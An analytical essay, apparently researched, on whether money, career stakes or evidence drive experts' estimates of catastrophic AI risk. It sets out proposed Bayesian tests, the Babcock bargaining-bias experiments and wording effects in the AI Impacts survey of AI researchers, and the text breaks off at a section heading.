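# Testing whether incentives or evidence drive AI risk estimates

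## The claim that funding inflates AI risk estimates

An AI risk estimate is a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction, permanent human disempowerment or another defined catastrophe by a given date. People in the field often call it p(doom). These estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with human lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists some of the figures then circulating. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has given a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

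These figures are less alike than they look. Hubinger's has a deadline, while people usually quote Hinton's without one. Amodei's outcome could include disasters that most people survive. Comparing two estimates requires first checking that they concern the same event and the same date.

Company researchers and executives tend to give their estimates of AI risk in interviews and posts, academics in surveys, and staff of AI safety nonprofits in essays and reports. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, have given far lower estimates of extinction risk than AI experts have.

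AI safety, the work of preventing such outcomes, depends on a few large donors. One is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which funds the nonprofit Redwood Research among many others. Another is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Salon (2024) counts him among the biggest backers of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, two overlapping communities that supplied many of the field's early staff. AI companies also employ safety researchers and pay them partly in shares. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of philanthropic money also depends on AI companies listing on the stock market. So AI's commercial success will fund the salaries of some people who warn about AI.

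A person's stake is the income, career prospects or standing they would gain or lose if others came to believe that AI risk is high or low. The incentive-inflation hypothesis is that money, career or status makes people in AI safety give higher risk estimates than their evidence supports. The rival evidence-driven hypothesis is that their estimates follow arguments and observations, and would be much the same without the stake.

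### What the critics say

The best-known version of this claim comes from the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrows a distinction that economists draw from the American prohibition of alcohol. "Baptists" wanted the ban because they believed drink ruined lives, and "bootleggers" wanted it because they sold illegal drink. Andreessen's main bootleggers are AI executives who hope regulation will shut out competitors, but he also includes the whole profession of AI safety experts and risk researchers, who he says "are paid to be doomers". He thinks anyone who receives a salary or a grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too.

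A month later, people who know the field from inside raised the same charge. *tetlock on low ai xrisk*, a July 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why superforecasters in a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave a much lower risk of extinction from AI than experts did. One participant's explanation was that safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the danger. When another called this baffling, the reply was that safety workers' whole job security and place in society depend on the risk being high. This claim is more about keeping a job than getting rich, since a safety researcher who concluded that the risk was one in a million would undermine the reason for her own job.

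Critics have also applied the argument to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades. They note that MIRI has paid its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, about $600,000 a year and its president, Nate Soares, $235,000, and argue that the two would lose this income if they announced that the risk was tiny. They add that both men's skills transfer poorly to other work, which would make the loss worse. The person who pressed this case hardest on the Effective Altruism Forum did not believe it. They were responding to an accusation that the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to speed up automation, had played down AI risk for money, and used the MIRI example to show how easily the same kind of accusation can be made against people who warn about the risk.

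Before the dispute over p(doom), critics inside the rationalist community were already making this argument about timelines, the forecasts of when AI will match human abilities. By 2019, they were arguing that short timelines attract money, because a leader seeking a large grant has to claim that the project can deliver soon. They had a precedent in the 1980s, when American scientists raised the alarm about Japan's Fifth Generation computing project. Some of those scientists later said in private that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to win government support. The critics also distrusted organisations that called their reasons for short timelines too dangerous to publish, since outsiders could not check them. Timelines are one input to risk estimates, because anyone who expects an AI catastrophe before 2035 must also expect very capable AI by then.

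Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a related complaint about one survey of AI risk, pointing to its funding links with effective altruism and the way its authors framed the questions. If that complaint is right, the bias comes from the people who wrote the questionnaire, and the researchers who answered it may have no stake in the result.

### What the defenders answer

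The most common reply is that AI safety is a bad way to get rich. A participant in *tetlock on low ai xrisk* doubted that it would make a list of the thousand best career strategies for someone who wanted wealth and fame. MIRI's defenders made the same point by comparing pay. They said that an AI company offers a comparable researcher as much salary plus a large block of shares, and that Soares worked at Google and Microsoft before he joined MIRI. On this view, safety staff give up money to do their work, and someone who wanted to fit his beliefs to profit would lower his estimate of the risk.

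That holds for people whom AI companies would hire, but much less for a policy analyst, a writer or a community organiser, whose next-best job may pay half as much. It also leaves out status. A leading voice on AI risk might earn more as a mid-level engineer but would almost certainly have less status. Anyone who tests the charge therefore has to measure each person's stake separately.

Yudkowsky has responded that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, partly so that he would have the savings to change his mind in public if he needed to. He also says that he has already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told a funder who wanted rapid progress toward AI that making it safe might be a problem, and in the early 2020s he announced that technical safety work would not be finished in time. Both are real reversals, and the first put his funding at risk. But he became more alarmed each time,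 so they are weak evidence about what happens to someone in his position who becomes less alarmed.

Defenders also point out that the other side has a financial stake, since AI developers and their investors profit if the public thinks AI products are safe. TIME observed that Andreessen had invested heavily in the future he was promoting. His fund backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023.

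Critics disagree about whether AI companies profit from raising alarm about AI or from calming it, and have accused the same firms of both. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that predictions of disaster bring AI companies press coverage and impress their investors. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's figure for either a blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock listing.

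*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the fullest answer to the charge against companies. Alexander argues that AI researchers with no company ties are about as worried as those with them. He shows that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and before he worked in technology. He also lists people who gave up money to speak, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI.

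These are good points against the idea of a corporate plot. They are weaker as a defence of nonprofit staff, because several people on Alexander's list left companies to start or join organisations that warn about AI, and a determined critic will say that they exchanged one stake for another. Alexander himself makes a similar argument when he remarks that Yann LeCun, the one unworried member of the trio known as the godfathers of AI, runs a $3 billion AI company.

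### An explanation that is easy to vary

A participant in *tetlock on low ai xrisk* raised a deeper objection than the arguments about pay, complaining that the incentive story is "so easy to vary". The story can be reversed to explain why AI developers give low estimates, and every step still works if AI is replaced with nuclear war or climate change. Because it fits any field and either direction, it explains very little about why AI risk estimates in particular would be inflated.

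The complaint can be made precise with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. People who work on AI safety would lose their jobs if everyone thought AI was safe. This observation is practically certain under both the incentive-inflation hypothesis and the evidence-driven hypothesis, because any profession that deals with a danger would lose work if people thought the danger didn't exist. The ratio is therefore 1, and a reader who put the odds of inflation at one to three before hearing about the jobs should keep the same odds afterwards.

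The critics of 2019 faced the same objection, that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about biases in favour of long timelines. For example, researchers who had lived through earlier collapses in AI funding feared another bubble, and distant dates sounded more respectable. The critics replied that a court hears each side make its own case and does not dismiss the prosecutor because a defence is possible. Their reply is fair within limits, since the objection does not make the charge false. The participant who called the charge easy to vary also thought that motivated reasoning might explain part of the gap between experts and superforecasters, but he wanted further evidence before he believed it.

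### Strategic reporting, motivated belief and selection

Part of the trouble is that "they say it because they are paid to" can mean three different things, and they leave different traces.

*Strategic reporting* is stating an estimate that differs from one's own belief in order to benefit. For example, a nonprofit director might privately think the risk is 2% but tell a donor it is 10% because the grant is up for renewal. An anonymous survey or a bet might reveal the director's actual estimate.

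*Motivated belief* is a sincere belief distorted by self-interest. For example, a researcher might look for flaws in every reassuring paper but accept alarming ones without much scrutiny, and after five years believe the risk is 10%. She would give the same estimate anonymously and bet on it. Andreessen grants that his "Baptists" are sincere and that a polygraph would show it. The 2019 critics also thought most of the distortion was unconscious, and other forum members objected strongly to their calling it a lie or a scam.

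People on both sides confuse strategic reporting with motivated belief. One of Mechanize's founders defended himself by saying that if he were after money, he could have kept quiet or started a company with a safety label. This is a decent defence against a charge of strategic reporting, but not against one of motivated belief, because, as another forum member told him, people will give up a lot to keep believing a flattering story about themselves. The founder also argued that friends and colleagues shape opinions far more than money does. If he is right, cutting someone's salary might not change their estimate, even if the estimate is badly biased.

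*Selection* is a difference between groups caused by who joins or leaves them, rather than by anyone changing their mind. Suppose that in a class of 100 graduates, 90 put the risk at 1% and 10 put it at 20%, so the class average is 2.9%. If those ten take jobs in AI safety and the rest go elsewhere, the average in the field is 20%, even though no one changed their estimate because of a salary.

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon feared AI long before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Goertzel is disputing the story that Coxon was an engineer who became frightened by his own work. If he is right, Coxon's job did not create the fear, which Goertzel calls heartfelt.

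Selection can also lower a group's risk estimates. Forecasters who thought the risk was above 1% may have left general forecasting to work on AI safety, which would leave behind those with lower estimates. In the study that prompted the 2023 exchange, 42% of the AI experts had been to an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That difference could explain some of the gap between their estimates without anyone having distorted their beliefs, but it does not show which group was right. The experts may have gone to the meetups because they already found the arguments convincing.

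Funding can also affect who works in the field. If a donor funds only applicants who are worried about AI risk, the field will end up worried, even if everyone in it is honest and would think the same unpaid. This doesn't inflate anyone's estimate, but it is a reason for outsiders to be careful about treating the field's average as a representative sample of informed opinion.

### Why a motive is not a refutation

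The timelines dispute shows how arguing from motive alone can mislead. Critics in 2019 were right that executives and fundraisers gained from predicting rapid progress. But AI then advanced much faster than those critics expected, so the boosters were closer to the truth despite their motive to exaggerate.

An expert's financial stake affects how much to trust them when their reasoning can't be checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unbiased expert raises the alarm 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not. Her alarm has a likelihood ratio of 4 and should raise a listener's estimate of the danger substantially. A biased expert raises the alarm 95% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it is not. His alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so it should raise the estimate only slightly. If a listener learns that an expert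 would have said 10% whatever the evidence, the listener should return to their earlier estimate, which need not be close to zero.

How much to discount the estimates depends on how large the bias is, and nothing in these exchanges measures that. A bias that raised an estimate from 9% to 10% would hardly matter, but one that raised it from 0.1% to 10% would undermine much of the case for the field's funding. Andreessen concedes that impugning motives is not enough, and he asks those who fear AI what their testable hypothesis is and what would falsify it. His own remark about paid doomers has to meet the same demand. One participant in the 2019 argument suggested, as a first step, asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, in either direction, and counting the answers.

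## Turning the claim into predictions that could fail

Suppose a large grantmaker halves its AI safety budget next year. Someone who thinks grant recipients exaggerate the danger for money should predict that the recipients' stated risk estimates will fall. If the estimates stay the same, that person should become less confident in that claim. The prediction has to come before anyone sees the data, because almost any result looks predictable to people who already know it.

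Strategic reporting, motivated belief, selection and the evidence-driven hypothesis lead to different predictions. The table below lists them for the case where incentives favor high estimates.

| Observation | Strategic reporting | Motivated belief | Selection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding rises or falls | Stated estimates follow the money within months | Estimates follow the money over years | The group's average may move, but individuals' estimates don't | Money has no effect, though the same news may move both |
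| A person leaves the field | Estimate drops soon afterwards | Estimate drifts down slowly, if at all | Leavers were already less worried; no change afterwards | Estimate moves only with the news |
| Funded people compared with unfunded people who used to share their views | Funded people give higher estimates in public | Funded people give higher estimates in public and in private | No gap | No gap, if both groups know the same things |
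| Capability news arrives | Stated estimates rise on alarming news and barely fall on reassuring news | The same lopsided pattern, in private too | Individuals react as outsiders do; newcomers may shift the average | Estimates move both ways, as outsiders' do |
| Answers are private or paid for accuracy | Estimates drop | Little change | No change | No change |

*Funding.* Someone who reports strategically has a reason to change her estimate as soon as the reward changes, perhaps in her next grant application. Motivated belief should respond more slowly, because it builds up over years of reading and conversation. Selection could also lower the average if a boom brings in people who care more about the salary than the danger, and a bust might raise it again by driving them out. A tester can rule this out by following the same people over time. If evidence drives the estimates, funding should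 have no effect of its own, but funding and estimates may still rise together, since an impressive new model can alarm researchers and donors in the same month.

Applicants compete harder for money when it is short, so some might also exaggerate more then. Either version of the incentive story is reasonable, but a critic has to choose one in advance, because keeping both would explain a rise or a fall in risk estimates equally well.

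*Leaving.* Suppose a researcher who puts the risk at 20% leaves an AI safety nonprofit to teach physics. If she had been reporting strategically, she could soon start giving her real figure, unless she hoped to come back. If her belief was motivated, she no longer has a job to protect, but she still has her old friends and public statements, so her estimate might take years to fall, if it fell at all. A steady estimate is therefore only weak evidence against motivated belief. Under the selection hypothesis, she left because she had stopped worrying, so her estimate fell before she left. Under the evidence-driven hypothesis, her estimate should keep moving as her former colleagues' estimates do. Since neither of these last two hypotheses predicts a drop after she leaves, telling them apart requires an estimate from well before she resigned.

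One test compares funded and unfunded people who held similar views before the money arrived. Strategic reporting predicts a gap only in their public statements, while motivated belief predicts a gap in their private answers as well. Selection predicts no gap between these matched groups, even if funded and unfunded people as a whole differ widely. The evidence-driven hypothesis also predicts no gap, except that a full-time researcher reads more than an unpaid enthusiast, and the extra reading may raise her estimate if the arguments are good. The tester should therefore also match people on how much they know, but not on whether they now accept particular arguments for danger. If money makes weak arguments look strong, comparing people who accept the same arguments would hide the effect.

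*Capability news.* Someone with a stake in high risk might raise his estimate after a frightening benchmark result but find reasons not to lower it after a weak one. Strategic reporting would produce this asymmetry only in what he says, whereas motivated belief would also produce it in what he thinks. Under selection, each person reacts much as a comparable outsider would, though the news may raise the field's average by drawing in worried newcomers. If evidence drives the estimates, they should move in both directions, and nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Many people will rightly leave their estimates unchanged because they already expected the result.

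People can be asked for their estimates privately or paid for accuracy. Privacy removes the reward for exaggerating, and payment means that exaggerating loses money, so a strategic reporter should give a lower number under either. Someone with a motivated belief will repeat her number because she believes it, though payment might make her check her reasoning a little harder. If selection or evidence explains the estimates, they should not change. The test is therefore very good at detecting strategic reporting but little else. If estimates don't drop, people probably mean what they say, but they could still be wrong.

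### Which way the money pushes

Every prediction in the table about money reverses if funders prefer moderate estimates. Grant recipients would then give lower estimates than similar people without grants, and their estimates would rise when they left the field or answered anonymously. A researcher who assumed that funders reward high estimates would see grant recipients giving low ones and report that incentives had no effect, when she had found one. She needs to establish what funders reward before she looks at the estimates.

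In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claims that Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, rewarded moderate views for years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In his account, two reports represented its outlook. Ajeya Cotra's put the median date for transformative AI about 30 years away as late as 2020, and Joe Carlsmith's put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalls staff telling him in person that views like these would govern MIRI's chances of a grant. If he is right, an applicant who thought the risk was 50% had a financial reason to give a lower estimate.

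He also thinks the incentive later reversed. Before ChatGPT, he says, short timelines drew contemptuous looks from people whose opinion mattered to the funder, while afterwards a person could lose credit for expecting AI to take more than 30 years. If he is right, a test that pooled estimates from 2018 to 2025 would combine two opposite incentives, and their effects could cancel out.

People who knew the organisation disputed much of this. According to one reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, many staff put the risk above 10% and expected AI within 30 years, and most of the AI safety money went to work on the more dangerous and imminent scenarios. Yudkowsky had also criticised "Oxford EAs", the effective altruists around the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Another commenter shared results from a 2017 exercise in which eight of the institute's staff drew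 probability curves for the arrival of human-level AI without seeing each other's. Their median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. Another commenter reported that the philosopher Toby Ord's median in 2017 was 15 years away.

These figures are good evidence about what the staff believed, and they make Yudkowsky's picture of a uniformly complacent circle hard to accept. They are weaker evidence about incentives, because applicants respond to what they think the funder wants to hear. If grantmakers privately put the risk at 20% while applicants heard 5%, the money still pushed estimates down. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about the pressure on applicants even if he was wrong about what Open Philanthropy's staff believed.

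According to one recollection from the discussion, about two people close to Open Philanthropy said at a private talk in 2018 that they wanted to take short timelines seriously, but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They feared that publicity would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. If the recollection is accurate, some people in this circle sounded calmer in public than in private to avoid speeding up AI. A gap between public and private answers is therefore a sign of strategic reporting, but it doesn't show that the motive is financial.

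Funders might also favor middling estimates. A donor has little reason to fund someone who thinks the danger is negligible, and may not want to fund someone who thinks doom is certain. In late 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. If applicants treated that range as a target, low estimates would rise and high estimates would fall. The average might not change, but an incentive effect would make funded people's estimates less spread out than unfunded people's.

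A tester can determine which way incentives push estimates by asking past applicants what estimate they thought would help them with each funder in each year. She can also check whether applicants who had published high estimates won more grants than equally qualified applicants who had published low ones. The people who collect this information should not see the estimates it will later be used to explain.

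### How much an observation is worth

Once the direction is clear, a likelihood ratio gives the weight of each observation. Write I for the incentive-inflation hypothesis, E for the evidence-driven hypothesis and O for the observation:

$$\frac{P(I \mid O)}{P(E \mid O)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(E)} \times \frac{P(O \mid I)}{P(O \mid E)}$$

The odds after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the last fraction. The observation favours the incentives explanation if this ratio is above 1 and the evidence explanation if it is below 1.

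The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose funding for AI safety surges and risk estimates rise. A tester might give that a probability of 0.7 under the incentive-inflation hypothesis. She should give it nearly as high a probability under the evidence-driven hypothesis, say 0.6, because funding tends to surge when AI is advancing quickly, and rapid advances give honest people a reason to worry. The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2.

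Suppose funding falls and estimates rise. If funding drives the estimates, this result would be surprising, so the tester gives it a probability of 0.15. If evidence drives them, the fall in funding doesn't matter and new evidence could move the estimates either way, so she gives it 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.15/0.5, or 0.3. The next table shows how each result changes the view of a reader who starts at even odds.

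| Observation | Probability under incentives | Probability under evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that incentives are the explanation, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding surges, estimates rise | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 54% |
| Funding surges, estimates don't rise | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Funding falls, estimates rise | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 23% |
| Funding falls, estimates don't rise | 0.85 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 63% |

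A surge in funding barely changes the reader's view, whether or not estimates rise. A fall in funding changes it a lot if estimates rise and a fair amount if they don't, so it tests both sides. With these numbers, it would take about eight separate surges with rising estimates to cancel out one rise in estimates during a fall in funding. A collapse in funding, such as the one after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in 2022, can therefore be more informative than years of growth.

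The answer depends on probabilities that people will disagree about. A critic who thinks applicants exaggerate more when they are short of money might replace the 0.15 with 0.4. The ratio then becomes 0.8, and he learns very little from the observation. That change is fair if he makes it before seeing the result and also lowers his 0.7 for the surge, since on his theory people should exaggerate less when money is plentiful. It helps if a critic and a defender each write down their probabilities, because an observation that moves both in the same direction is useful even if they never agree on exactly how strong the evidence is.

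Multiplying ratios works only when the observations are independent, so two surveys of the same people in the same month count as roughly one. Incentives and evidence can also both influence estimates. The hypothesis that money raises estimates by 10% makes very different predictions from the hypothesis that it raises them tenfold, so each side should say how large an effect it expects.

The method can also measure how much confidence in the charge a critic should lose when he retreats from one version of it to another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that estimates in an anonymous survey will drop with probability 0.8 if people report strategically, but only 0.1 if they hold motivated beliefs or follow the evidence. A critic divides his suspicion equally between strategic reporting and motivated belief, and the survey finds no drop. He can say that people must have sincerely talked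 themselves into their estimates, and he may be right. But the probability of no drop was only 0.55 under his charge as a whole (the average of 0.2 and 0.9), compared with 0.9 under the evidence-driven hypothesis. If he started at even odds between the two, he should now give the charge a probability of about 38%, with most of that on motivated belief.

### Taking a side before or after reading the case

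Motivated belief is the hardest of these explanations to test because people with motivated beliefs pass every check on honesty. The best-known laboratory demonstration comes from *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, 1995). Autor (2006) describes the design in detail in the lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*.

Students worked in pairs on a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had read them. A judge had already read the material and set an award of $30,560, but the students did not know the amount. Before bargaining, each student guessed the award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and named a settlement that a neutral person would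 think fair. The other side did not see these answers, so students had no reason to bluff.

The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle, submitting bids every five minutes. Each failed round cost both students $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied. They played for real money, at $1 for every $10,000.

The experimenters changed only the order of events. Some students learned which side they were on before they read the testimony. The others read it, guessed the award, and only then learned their side.

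When students knew their side from the start, the motorcyclists predicted significantly higher awards than the drivers did. This bias was smaller when students learned their side late, and those pairs reached agreement more often and more quickly. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that the plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants' across their experiments with randomly assigned roles. The guesses were private and students were paid for accuracy, though only a dollar, so the gap looks much more like motivated belief than strategic reporting.

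The smaller gap in the late group is expected, because those students had no side when they made their guesses. They also settled more easily once they had a side, which is more informative because it suggests they did not bend their estimates as soon as they had something to gain. According to Autor's slides, the design relies on people finding it easier to process new information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also traces the bias to selective evaluation of information.

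The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role first. But the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis shifted most of the credibility to a model with no effect. They still judged the replication a success, partly because how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of role on settlement. The experiment is therefore useful for making predictions about AI safety, though it gives little indication of how large any bias there would be.

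For AI risk, the experiment suggests recording whether people formed their views before or after they acquired a stake. For example, one employee of a nonprofit might have written in a blog post as a student that the risk was 15%, and taken the job years later. Another employee of the same nonprofit might have joined as an accountant with no opinion and read her first paper on AI risk after she started. If the laboratory result carries over, the job is more likely to distort the accountant's estimate.

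A tester should measure how far each person's estimate moved after the job began, rather than compare their current estimates. People with early views often joined because they were worried, so they could have the higher numbers even if the salary biased only the latecomers. But the accountant's estimate could also have moved because she was learning about the subject for the first time. The tester should therefore compare her with someone like a journalist who started covering AI in the same year, read the same material and has a job that doesn't depend on the answer.

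Random assignment would be a cleaner test because selection could not explain the result. Lawyers tend to overrate their own clients' cases, but that may be partly because they choose whom to represent, which the students in the experiment did not. An experimenter could give volunteers the same packet of arguments about AI risk and pay them to argue for a randomly assigned high or low estimate, telling half of them their side before they read and half after. A panel of neutral readers could take the judge's place. One weakness is that the stakes would be tiny compared with a career.

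*Creating Convergence* also tested a remedy. 98 business students learned their roles before they read the same lawsuit, and half of the pairs then had to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In earlier work, the researchers had simply told people about the bias, which made no difference. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune. If that carries over to AI safety, asking staff to declare their conflicts of interest may do little to make their estimates more accurate.

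A survey could use the same device by asking a random half of respondents to write down the weakest points in their own position before estimating AI risk. If this lowers the estimates of people with a stake in high estimates much more than those of unpaid people who started with the same estimates, motivated belief becomes more likely. If both groups shift equally, the result shows only that people change their estimates when they reconsider their position.

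### Tests that go wrong before they start

A researcher can ruin a test by choosing her prediction after she has seen the data. Suppose she can measure funding in three ways, allow for four delays between funding and a change in belief, and take estimates from six surveys. That gives her 72 possible tests. Even if money had no effect, she should expect three or four of them to look statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. If she publishes only those, her case will look strong to readers. Before she opens the files, she can prevent this by naming the measure, the delay, the survey and the smallest change that would count.

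Yudkowsky partly did this in his challenge to Open Philanthropy. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial funding, or that the organisation had put its reputation behind such views. He set the release of ChatGPT as the cut-off and said in advance that internal debate and forum posts would not change his mind. A defender could fairly object that this demanding standard excludes much of the available evidence, but his critics at least knew what to look for.

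Other tests fail because both sides predict the same result. For example, AI safety researchers give higher risk estimates than the general public. This would happen if they were exaggerating, had talked themselves into believing the risk was high, had joined the field because they were already worried, or knew more about the risk. A larger survey could measure the difference more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

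A hypothesis can also survive because its supporters stretch it to fit each new result. One example comes from the argument about Open Philanthropy, when it turned to whether pressure from the funder could explain why superforecasters' AI forecasts had been so cautious. One participant pointed out that Cotra's 2020 report had predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. If they had been leaning towards the funder's views, they should have predicted much faster progress. Yudkowsky replied that Open Philanthropy might have signalled that it wanted disagreement, but only in the direction of longer timelines and lower risk. As evidence, he said that its contest for essays challenging its views had given all the prize money to such arguments.

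He may be right, but under the revised account, the funder's influence could explain both forecasts that matched its views and forecasts that were far more cautious. The revised account therefore needs support from a new prediction. One possible prediction is that forecasters working without Open Philanthropy's money should have done better. The same participant said that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned his own AI forecasts, apparently without that money, and that those forecasters also greatly underestimated progress. This is only modest evidence against the revised account, because Steinhardt was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time.

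## Measuring what people believe about AI risk

To find out whether a grant changed someone's estimate, a tester needs two estimates given in answer to the same question. These are hard to get because small changes in how a question is asked can have large effects. A small change of wording has doubled AI researchers' median answer, and one change of format changed college graduates' answers by a factor of almost a million. A bias caused by money could be smaller than either of these effects.

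### The AI Impacts survey

The most quoted figures on what AI researchers believe come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey the group ran in October 2023. The group collected the names of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, found working email addresses for about 18,500 of them, and offered a $50 reward. The invitation did not mention risk. 2,778 researchers responded, a response rate of 15%.

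These researchers are useful for testing the incentives claim because few of them stand to gain from high risk estimates. Most do not work on AI safety, and many earn their living by making AI more capable. Only 10.3% said they had taken a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts treats that figure as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% among both industry and university researchers.

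The survey's response rate was 15%, so worried people could have been more likely to reply than others. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, addresses this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods. The median estimate was 5% both overall and among researchers who had given the subject little or very little thought. About 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit when they saw a question about extinction. This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median, but weaker evidence about the 85% who never replied. If all of them put the risk below 1%, the median for the whole profession would be below 1% too. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see what difference it makes. A cheaper check would compare people who replied at once with people who needed several reminders.

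AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results by late 2026. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that they should be out soon. The 5% figure therefore comes from answers that are more than three years old.

Newer surveys mostly do not measure risk estimates. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That does not reveal their risk estimates, because a researcher who puts the risk at 2% might want a pause, while one who puts it at 20% might oppose it for fear that a rival country would carry on. Tech Brew (2025) covered a University College London survey of more than 4,200 researchers, in which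 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9% saw more risks than benefits. These results are compatible with a median risk estimate of 5%. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction. Nearly all respondents also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people.

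| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, once machines can do every task better | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

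Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third estimate should be no higher than the first, but its median is twice as high. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held much the same beliefs. A gap this large between their mean answers would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. This error closely resembles the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. A critic who asked safety researchers about losing control, and outsiders about AI in general, would find a gap even if the two groups agreed.

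Adding a 100-year limit did not change the median and lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. Either respondents expect any catastrophe to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit. The question in the last row had the lowest mean, even though it assumed that the machines will exist, which should raise the estimate if anything. The most likely reason is the format, since respondents had to split 100 points among five outcomes, which left fewer for the worst one.

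Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance that every *occupation* would be automated by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the 69-year difference.

They also cite an experiment by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and colleagues. College graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk about a million times lower when they were first shown the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own figures, because someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would type 5. That is a fair reply to the idea that respondents mistyped very small numbers, but it doesn't settle whether most people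 have a stable number in mind.

Grace adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates, although more thought should have exposed them to examples of rare events. But as her paper points out, worried people also think about AI risk more. Two consecutive tables in the preprint also contradict each other. In the first, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, while in the second, the same group's median is 5%. The comparison should therefore be checked against the raw data, which AI Impacts has published.

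### Which catastrophe, and by when

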